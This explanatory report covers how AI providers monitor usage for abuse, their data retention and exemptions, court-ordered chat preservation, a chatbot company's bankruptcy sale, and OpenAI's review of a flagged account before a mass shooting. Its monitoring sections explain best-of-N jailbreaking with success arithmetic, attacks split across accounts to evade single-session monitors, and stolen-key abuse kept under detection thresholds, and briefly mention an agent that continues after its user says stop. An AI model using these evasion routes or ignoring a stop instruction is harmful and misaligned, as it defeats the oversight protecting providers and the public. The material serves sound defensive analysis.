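# Privacy-preserving safety monitoring of AI services: narrow signals, human review and tamper-evident access logs

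## Why providers watch usage, and what limits on human access can mean

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run large language models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. A customer sends a prompt, and the model returns a response. The customer may be a person typing into a chat window, or a bank whose software makes millions of requests a day through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Prompts and responses are customer content, which can include patient records, unpublished financial accounts, source code or a lawyer's advice. Facts about usage, such as the account, the time and the number of requests, are metadata.

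Providers monitor usage of their AI services because a small share of it involves fraud, cyberattacks or attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Many business customers accept the need for monitoring but do not want strangers reading their material, often because law or professional duty limits who may see it. Help Net Security, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, reports that Anthropic's customers accepted review but objected to who would do it. Privacy-preserving safety monitoring tries to catch abuse while restricting what the provider stores, who reads it and what the monitoring system reports.

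### The path of one request

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and others on its Azure cloud, publishes an unusually full account of how it handles requests. A safety classifier, an automated system that scores text for signs of a defined kind of misuse, checks the prompt as it arrives and the answer as the model produces it. It can block either immediately. The model stores neither, so any record that remains was saved by another part of the service.

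AI services store data for two reasons. The first is to support features that need it later, such as resuming a conversation; OpenAI calls this data application state. The second is to monitor for abuse. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs can contain prompts and responses, along with the scores classifiers gave them, so OpenAI may keep a customer's content even if the customer uses no feature that stores application state.

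Microsoft uses algorithms to look for signs of recurring abuse, such as how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers its classifiers. When they find such signs, the system may select a sample of that customer's prompts and responses for review. By default, an AI model reviews the sample, and the system stores no content for this review. Microsoft adds human review where it considers this necessary, and for that purpose it keeps prompts and responses in a separate store, partitioned by customer. After a team manager approves access, an authorised employee on a secured workstation can fetch individual records by request number, read them, and confirm or correct the classifier's verdict.

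Software can therefore read the content at several points, starting when it arrives, while employees review it only from the store. Removing the store ends this human review, but software can still read the content. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review for abuse monitoring, and says automated review may continue. Anthropic has a similar rule for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep customer content after processing a request, with stated exceptions. Some customers may temporarily use its most capable models on ZDR terms, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that real-time classifiers still apply to all of their traffic.

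### What a check on single requests misses

Providers say they need to keep some data even if a classifier reads every request as it passes, because some abuse looks harmless, or fails without causing harm, in any single request.

Repetition is the simplest case. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different wordings of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each wording has a 1% chance, the chance that 300 of them all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, which gives the attacker about a 95% chance of success. Sixty-nine tries are enough for an even chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, a classifier that stops one wording will tend to stop similar ones, but more attempts still improve the attacker's chances. Under the same assumption, a classifier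 that lets through only one wording in a thousand raises the number of tries needed for a 95% chance to about 3,000, which a script can easily send. The attack is much easier to detect if the system keeps a record of failed attempts, because few honest customers send hundreds of variants of a request that the service keeps refusing.

Attackers can also split their work across sessions or accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers pursued thirty targets by breaking the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's tests on simulated traffic, a monitor that judged one session at a time caught nearly every attack contained in a single conversation, at modest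 false-positive rates, but only about 20% when the same kind of attack was spread across several accounts.

The proposed monitor uses a memory of earlier requests to group each new request with similar ones from any account. It adds up weak warning signs within each group and passes the few suspicious groups to a language model, which reads the related sessions together. With 100 harmless conversations for every malicious one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, compared with 55% caught by the best single-session monitor at the same error rate. Both did better with ten harmless conversations for every malicious one. The memory also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same trick under new accounts.

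That gain is real but moderate, and Brown and colleagues say it does not solve the problem. The monitor also reduces privacy, because it keeps the text of earlier requests and shows some of them to another model when a later request resembles them. Some of those earlier requests will come from people who did nothing wrong. The figures measure whether memory helps, but not how many days of it a provider needs.

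Stolen credentials pose a different problem because the account is genuine. Business Standard (2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which thieves use a company's cloud identity or API key to run AI models at the company's expense. They may have no interest in the company's data. Help Net Security notes that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one by one, and the theft shows only as abnormal behaviour over time. Metadata can help detect such theft without anyone reading the content. A key that normally sends a few hundred requests in office hours but suddenly sends fifty thousand overnight deserves attention whatever the requests contain. A thief who stays within the victim's usual volume would be harder to find this way.

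OpenAI and Anthropic agree that checking interactions one at a time can miss misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's existing checks for zero data retention (ZDR) customers work this way, and can miss repeated probing, coordination between accounts and threats disguised as routine research. It also describes a risk that involves no human attacker, in which an AI agent continues after its user has told it to stop. The two companies have differed over where the accumulated record should be stored and who may read it.

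### Rare abuse and the flood of false flags

When a monitoring system detects a pattern that suggests misuse, it flags the interaction or account. Most flags are wrong, even when the classifier is good, because misuse is so rare that a small error rate on legitimate use produces more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose a service has 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 malicious sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is about 0.94%.

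*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test set for monitors of language models, gives the general formula. Write π for the malicious share of all sessions, s for the share of malicious sessions caught, and f for the share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When π is as small as one in 100,000, precision depends almost entirely on f. A perfect catch rate would lift precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one in 105,000 harmless sessions. The table shows variations on this example, all with a 95% catch rate.

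| Malicious sessions in 10 million | Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags (about) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 1.47% | 95 | 147,000 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 10% | 95 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

The last two rows use error rates from research. Brown and colleagues compared their monitors at a rate of 1.47%. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) set a ceiling of 10% in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, which compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Harmless cases in such a benchmark are often built to resemble the harmful ones, so error rates on everyday traffic should be lower. Still, a monitor that does well in a paper can be far too inaccurate for a large service to act on its flags automatically. Pramod and colleagues allow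 for this by setting a fixed limit on false alarms. The operator chooses the threshold for a flag according to how many false alarms its reviewers can work through, and accepts whatever catch rate results.

How precise flags need to be depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates this with fraudulent calls, where a call-back before a large money transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. A precision of 1% may be tolerable if a flag only triggers a closer automated check, but if a flag closes the account, the provider in the example cuts off about 105 innocent sessions for every malicious one.

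So a person or an automated system has to sort the flags. At five minutes each, 10,095 flags would take one reviewer about 21 working weeks. A second automated check can reduce that number. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and discards 99% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false flags remain, which a person could read in two working days. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but they often make the same ones, because a security researcher's request can look like an attack to both.

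That example also shows why telling misuse from legitimate use usually requires the content. An alert reading "cyberattack, high severity" doesn't show whether the customer is attacking someone else's systems or testing its own. The prompts might show which, and so might knowledge of the customer's business, which the customer has but the provider generally lacks.

If reviewers opened every flagged session in the original example, more than 99 of every 100 they read would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. Better classifiers reduce this intrusion on innocent people's privacy as much as any confidentiality rule does.

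### "No employee can read it" and "no system of ours can read it"

Providers use similar phrases to describe different limits on access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes data that employees cannot see from data that the company's software cannot see. To scan stored data for misuse, software that the company wrote has to unlock and read it, wherever it is stored.

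*Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) sets out OpenAI's aim of keeping users' data private even from its own employees, while automated systems monitor for serious misuse and the gravest risks may go to a human reviewer. These aims are compatible, since most people would rather have a program scan their letters than a stranger read them. But the program's owner decides what it looks for and what it reports, and can change both. A scanner that reports only signs of cyberattack today could report something else after an update, without any employee reading users' data.

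A service can go further and make the content unreadable to its own systems. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a method for running a model across two servers so that the provider never sees the prompt. It acknowledges in its impact statement that this may complicate abuse prevention, which relies on seeing what users ask. It suggests strict control over who may use the service, limits on the number of requests, and checks on outputs where the system deliberately reveals them. Request limits would hinder the 300-wordings attack but do little against a patient attacker with several accounts.

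### Four questions to put to any arrangement

Readers can compare providers' arrangements by asking what the service keeps and for how long, who or what can read it, what leaves the protected store (a full transcript, a summary or only an alert), and who can check that the provider kept to the rules.

Customers have arrived at similar questions. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, an industry body reports that eight of its members worked with the company on running frontier models inside a major bank. The members wanted to establish who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see and when a human may look. How to check the answers is often the hardest question, and it is also the one most easily left out.

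A Microsoft customer with approval to switch off storage for abuse monitoring can check that the "ContentLogging" setting in its own account is "false". This gives the customer more than a contractual promise, since the check would reveal a simple failure to apply the exemption. But Microsoft's own system reports the value, so the customer sees how the service is configured and can't independently verify what Microsoft's servers store.

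### What a guarantee can rest on

Some guarantees rest on a promise or contract, which can cover even matters that no technology can enforce, such as what a reviewer does with something already read. A customer who discovers a breach may have a legal remedy, but breaches are hard to discover because the evidence usually lies on the provider's servers. Terms can also change. For example, Anthropic reserves the right to modify or withdraw the temporary ZDR arrangement for its most capable models.

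Access control uses software to enforce the rule. A person can open a record only with the right role and, in Microsoft's case, a manager's approval for that access. This prevents many mistakes and keeps people from opening records out of casual curiosity. It restricts the reviewers more than it restricts the company, whose administrators assign the roles and can change the permissions.

Cryptography and special hardware can partly remove the provider's control over whether its staff can read customer data. An encryption key is a secret number that software uses to scramble data and to restore it. Without the key, the stored copy is unreadable. If the customer controls the key and can withdraw it, the provider's staff cannot open the stored copy on their own authority. Ordinary software must still decrypt the data to analyse it, and during that time the data is exposed on the machine that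 analyses it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses that gap. It is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that is designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its memory. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design that divides a model's work between a TEE and ordinary graphics chips, assumes that even the service provider cannot eavesdrop on the TEE, and treats everything on the ordinary chips as visible to the provider. The TEE's isolation is not guaranteed, and researchers have attacked such hardware. A customer also needs proof of which program runs inside the TEE, because that program could itself send prompts to the provider. Remote attestation is meant to provide this proof.

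After-the-fact evidence does not block misuse, but it lets someone discover it later, and the prospect of discovery may deter it. This evidence is usually an access log, which records who opened which data, when and for what stated reason. A log is weak evidence if its keeper can edit it unnoticed, so designers use hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data that change when the data changes. Hash chains and Merkle trees link these fingerprints to make the log tamper-evident, meaning that later alterations can be detected, provided that an outside party keeps an earlier fingerprint and checks the log against it. Even then, the log covers only the accesses that the system recorded.

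In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the team at OpenAI that builds privacy infrastructure, argues for technical limits on access because encryption, isolated hardware and attestation can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, without making human access routine. The talk also lists remaining difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates, each of which gives someone a good reason to look at user data or change the code.

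A single assurance often rests on several grounds. Anthropic tells customers of its most capable models that by default no employee can read their retained conversations, that a small set of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled access path, and that a log records every access. The restriction on staff is access control, and the log provides evidence after the fact. A customer who cannot inspect the permissions or the log has to take Anthropic's word for both.

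## OpenAI's 30-day API logs, the exemptions from them and a court order to keep chats

By default, OpenAI keeps what customers send through its API for up to 30 days so it can look for abuse that checks on single requests missed. Customers can apply for exemptions, and OpenAI can withdraw them. In 2025 a court ordered the company to stop deleting chats, and the effects of that order show which customers the limits on data retention protected.

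### What the logs hold and for how long

OpenAI says in its data-controls documentation for developers that it generates abuse monitoring logs for all API use. It may keep them beyond 30 days if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. OpenAI itself judges whether the second condition is met, and it states no maximum period for either.

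The retention period also varies by endpoint, the address a program calls to use a particular function. OpenAI lists no abuse-monitoring retention for transcribing or translating audio, and lists the period for stored conversations as "until deleted".

Separate rules govern application state. The Responses endpoint, one of the two main ways to get text from a model, saves each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or an expiry date passes. The Assistants service keeps objects indefinitely unless someone deletes them, and it retains deleted objects for another 30 days. A business that wants to know when its prompts will be gone therefore has to check the retention rules for the safety log and for every feature it uses.

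### Two exemptions

Customers with sensitive material can keep it out of the abuse monitoring logs if OpenAI approves their application. Approved customers must make sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies and must meet any legal duties to moderate or report content, so some of the work of catching abuse moves to them.

Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse logs on every endpoint, except for image and file inputs in rare cases. It doesn't change what OpenAI stores as application state, so if a customer with this exemption calls the Responses endpoint without turning storage off, OpenAI still keeps a copy of the response for at least 30 days. That copy is kept for the product rather than for safety monitoring, but a court can order OpenAI to preserve it.

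ZDR does the same for the logs and also restricts application state. On the two main text endpoints, OpenAI treats storage as off even if the customer's code turns it on, which protects customers who do so by mistake.

OpenAI lists many features as ineligible for ZDR: stored conversations, hosted agents, Assistants endpoints, searchable document stores, uploaded files, fine-tuning, evaluations and batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests for later processing. These may still store content when an organisation has ZDR switched on. An administrator can also disable the controls for a single project, so a bank with a ZDR agreement could still have one team whose prompts OpenAI logs for 30 days.

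Eligible endpoints can also store some data briefly. OpenAI may cache the intermediate numbers that a model computes from a prompt, so that it doesn't have to recompute them when the next prompt begins the same way. It encrypts this cache, holds it on the machine that ran the model and deletes it within 24 hours. It keeps audio answers for an hour so that a conversation can continue. If the model calls an outside tool during a request, the tool's operator applies its own retention rules to the data it receives. Even copies kept for much less time than the 30-day logs matter to a law firm that has promised its clients that no copy will outlast the request.

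### When OpenAI can withdraw an exemption

OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for either exemption, for particular customers, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under this arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation when the customer uses those models, and its staff may read it. Retention of other content doesn't change. OpenAI can instead move a customer to Private Retention, under which it stores encrypted content but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

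| Arrangement | Prompts and responses in abuse logs | Application state |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes, for up to 30 days on most endpoints | Depends on the feature |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No, apart from rare image and file inputs | Same as the default |
| ZDR | No, apart from rare image and file inputs | None on eligible endpoints, with short-lived exceptions |
| Safety Retention | Only content that classifiers flag, which staff may read | Same as before |

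Limiting Safety Retention to customers under suspicion makes flags more reliable. In the earlier example, where one session in 100,000 was malicious, fewer than 1% of the classifier's flags were correct. If one in 1,000 of the suspected customers' sessions is malicious, about 49% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Reviewers would still read many innocent sessions, but far fewer for each real case.

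OpenAI promises to tell affected customers in writing beforehand. This lets an innocent company stop sending its most sensitive material, but it also warns attackers. The investigation also starts late, because under ZDR OpenAI has no earlier prompts to review. Safety Retention covers only three of the endpoints ZDR customers can use, the two main text ones and one called Decisions.

### Microsoft's smaller store

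OpenAI logs most traffic before anyone suspects misuse. Microsoft stores less by default for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, keeping only the samples selected for human review. According to a post on Microsoft's community site, this material stays in the customer's region and Microsoft uses it only for moderation.

Microsoft also stored all Azure OpenAI prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, according to a September 2024 version of its privacy page quoted in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum. By February 2025 Microsoft had removed the statement, and Simon could find no mention of the 30 days on any related page.

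According to an answer on Microsoft's forum, modified abuse monitoring is the only way to get zero data retention on Azure, and it typically requires a managed account. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews content, and tells exempt customers to be ready to answer notices of suspected abuse so that their service is not interrupted. A security firm with the exemption may therefore have to explain to Microsoft that a test was authorised, possibly at short notice.

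### Why some images survive zero data retention

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when customers submit them. If the classifier detects a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even under ZDR. OpenAI says the law requires it to report apparent CSAM.

The duty to report comes from section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code. A provider must report to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children "as soon as reasonably possible" after it has actual knowledge of the relevant facts (Counsel Stack, *Reporting requirements of providers*). According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a report also counts under current law as a request to preserve the reported content for one year. OpenAI can therefore keep a reported image sent under ZDR far longer than an ordinary customer's prompts.

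The statute does not require providers to look for such images. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto (2025) attributes this to the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against searches by the government but not by private companies. If the government encourages or takes part in a company's search, a court may treat that search as the government's own. Appeals courts have upheld section 2258A because it requires only reporting. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

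The law therefore requires OpenAI to report and preserve what it finds, but OpenAI chose to scan. If it stopped scanning, this exception to ZDR would end, and customers could send such images with less risk of discovery. De Mello Barreto notes a perverse incentive, since a company that must report only what it finds may prefer not to search.

Manual review fits the legal test because a classifier's score only raises a suspicion, while a person can judge what the image shows. It also means strangers may see some innocent pictures. These could include clinical photographs of children sent by a hospital, even under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract.

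### What communications law permits

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), the main US statute on access to private messages, restricts when companies may read their users' communications. De Mello Barreto lists exceptions that leave room for safety monitoring. A provider may rely on its users' consent, the ordinary course of its business, or the need to protect its rights and property. Companies usually seek consent through a privacy policy, although critics often question whether that is legally sufficient.

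ECPA also lets a provider disclose content to law enforcement in response to proper legal process. A provider may disclose content voluntarily if it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury. de Mello Barreto concludes that AI companies have legal ways to share information about threats but no clear obligation to do so.

Under these exceptions, a 30-day log, human review of flagged prompts and ZDR can all be lawful, so a customer's protection comes mainly from the limits in its contract.

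Legislators could change that by requiring records of AI use. De Mello Barreto considers such a law, modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks record customers' identities and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Chats can reveal far more than bank records, so a duty to keep them might need stronger safeguards to survive in court. De Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and deleting the data after a set period unless a warrant preserves it. Such a law would rule out ZDR as OpenAI now offers it for any interaction the law covered.

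### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them under its retention rules and at users' request.

At a conference on 22 January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to order wholesale preservation. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws provided for it. By May, the company had not said whether it would do either. On 13 May 2025, Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*,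 Wang, 2025).

Wang rejected a request for reconsideration three days later. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang repeated at a hearing on 27 May that the order was not permanent and that the data would not become public. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein held that the court could infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

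The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers using ZDR endpoints as unaffected. The court clarified at the May hearing that the order did not cover Enterprise, although OpenAI may store Enterprise chats for as long as a customer's administrators choose. OpenAI said ZDR traffic was unaffected because it had stored nothing to preserve.

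OpenAI did not list Modified Abuse Monitoring among the exclusions. The difference between the two exemptions mattered in practice because responses saved as application state could be preserved, while prompts that never entered a log could not.

Suppose an ordinary API customer sends a million requests a day. OpenAI would normally hold about 30 million of them in its abuse logs at any time. From 13 May, the court order required OpenAI to keep requests past the 30-day limit. The obligation to retain new data ended 136 days later, on 26 September, by which time OpenAI would have held about 166 million of that customer's requests.

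On 9 October, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which records an agreement between the two sides. The order let OpenAI resume normal deletion but required it to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving output from accounts linked to more than 80 named web domains, most of them news sites.

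OpenAI said in October 2025 that it still held limited user data from April to September of that year. The April start is consistent with 30-day retention, since logs from mid-April would still have existed when the order arrived in mid-May. OpenAI stored this data separately and restricted access to a small, audited legal and security team, which could use it only to meet legal obligations. This reduced the risk of casual reading, but a customer whose April prompts should have been gone by May could not get them deleted.

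### Twenty million chats for the other side

The preservation order required OpenAI to keep data in its own systems. A later dispute was about giving chats to the publishers. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations in May 2025. The dispute eventually narrowed to a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed.

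On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused to reconsider in early December, finding that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order. Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI complied.

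OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers and produce only those, but Wang rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A search would have exposed fewer unrelated users, but the publishers would have had to rely on OpenAI to decide what was relevant. OpenAI says its process was meant to remove or mask personal details, and that access controls were designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Such measures lower the risk, but what people tell a chatbot can still identify them after software has deleted their names.

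A 30-day limit on API logs could not have kept these conversations out of court, because they were consumer chats, which ChatGPT keeps until the user deletes them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) says that OpenAI retains tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business. The 20 million were a fraction of one percent of those. The article also says that both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million user conversations in another case.

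Deleting logs also carries legal risk. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing, for two years, tools that could search for their content. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI had earlier denied a separate claim that it destroyed data. Still, a company facing such accusations has a reason to keep more data than its privacy policy suggests.

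### When the company itself changes hands

A lawsuit leaves the data with the provider, at least at first, but a provider in bankruptcy may sell it. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell substantially all of its assets. In a filing later that month, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about the sale of chats. Smalley (2026) also reports, in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, that the chatbot had told users who asked that it would share nothing without their explicit permission.

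Character.AI signed a $10 million contract on 16 November with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed three days earlier. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal required a court order allowing users' chats to be transferred without further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy rules after that.

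Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's plan to auction private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale would also have included the company's internal risk scores for users it had flagged. A buyer could read these scores, created to protect users, as a list of people who had once seemed vulnerable or dangerous. OpenAI's exemptions cover customer content, but the company makes no equivalent promise to discard classifier scores. These scores reveal less than a transcript but can still be damaging.

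The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. It denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says that under-18 users' accounts and data will not transfer.

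That exclusion addresses part of the attorneys general's objection. They had also opposed selling chats that adults wrote when they were minors, which the announcement does not mention. As of early December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close the deal around the end of the month.

### What a retention limit guarantees

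A retention limit protects customers from people who gain access to the provider's logs after their data has been deleted. If OpenAI erased an API prompt in April, a thief who breaks into its logs in June cannot take it, and a buyer or an opponent in a lawsuit cannot get it either. The limit gives no protection during the 30 days, when software scans the content and staff may read it. A court can also order the provider to stop deleting data, as the 2025 order did for API customers who had chosen OpenAI partly because of its 30-day rule.

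Customers also have to take deletion largely on trust, because they cannot search OpenAI's backups for prompts that should have been deleted. If OpenAI kept some, that might become known only through a leak, a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

ZDR gives stronger protection because in ordinary operation it leaves no log that a court could order preserved or a buyer could acquire. Someone who wanted a ZDR customer's prompts would have to make OpenAI start recording them, which the 2025 order did not require. OpenAI can itself decide to start recording through Safety Retention, after written notice. A customer that cannot accept this risk needs a contract that rules it out, or a setup where OpenAI never holds a copy that its staff can read.

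## Human review of flagged ChatGPT accounts and the decision to call the police

OpenAI can read what people write in ChatGPT, and its staff read some of the conversations that its software flags. A reviewer can judge whether someone describing a shooting is writing a novel, following the news or planning an attack. But this means strangers read things a user may have told nobody else, and sometimes have to decide whether to report that user to the police.

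In June 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to call the police about a ChatGPT user in British Columbia. It banned her but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), an August post about users in mental distress, briefly describes the procedure. When OpenAI detects someone planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team that knows the usage policies and can ban accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". At the time of the post, OpenAI did not refer people who talked of harming themselves, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

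Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many people were furious to learn of this. The German news site heise online said in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that it had asked whether OpenAI scanned every chat, including those of paying subscribers, and was still waiting for an answer. It also wondered whether a report would go to the police where the user lives or where OpenAI is based.

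Two months after the shooting, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). The company says detection relies on classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known harmful ones. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation and the exchanges around it, and look for patterns in the account over time. They work in secure systems with limited access and must follow confidentiality rules.

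A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. If the violation merits a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a longer investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others, whereas in 2025 it had said only that it might notify them.

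Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a report to the police, and a user may learn of the report only when an officer contacts them.

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations by default, but may receive an alert if software and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm. In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI promises to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. The company's April report contains no similar promise about what the police receive.

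OpenAI has since automated more of the early decisions. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat by itself if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

### The account OpenAI banned

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the account but, based on what it could see at the time, had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police.

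CGTN (2026), citing an account first published by The Wall Street Journal, reported that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees debated whether to report them. *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (CP24, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral and decided against it.

British Columbia's government alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A complaint described in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*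 (2026) alleges that two such recommendations were rejected. OpenAI is contesting the lawsuits.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company found it only after her name became public. The ban may also have made the danger harder to see, because it ended the record on her first account in June, and a reviewer who follows one account for months can notice when a user moves from talk to preparation.

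On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

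### Ottawa's demands

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives and met them on 24 February. He complained afterwards that they had presented no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

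O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. It had also loosened its criteria for referring users to police, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

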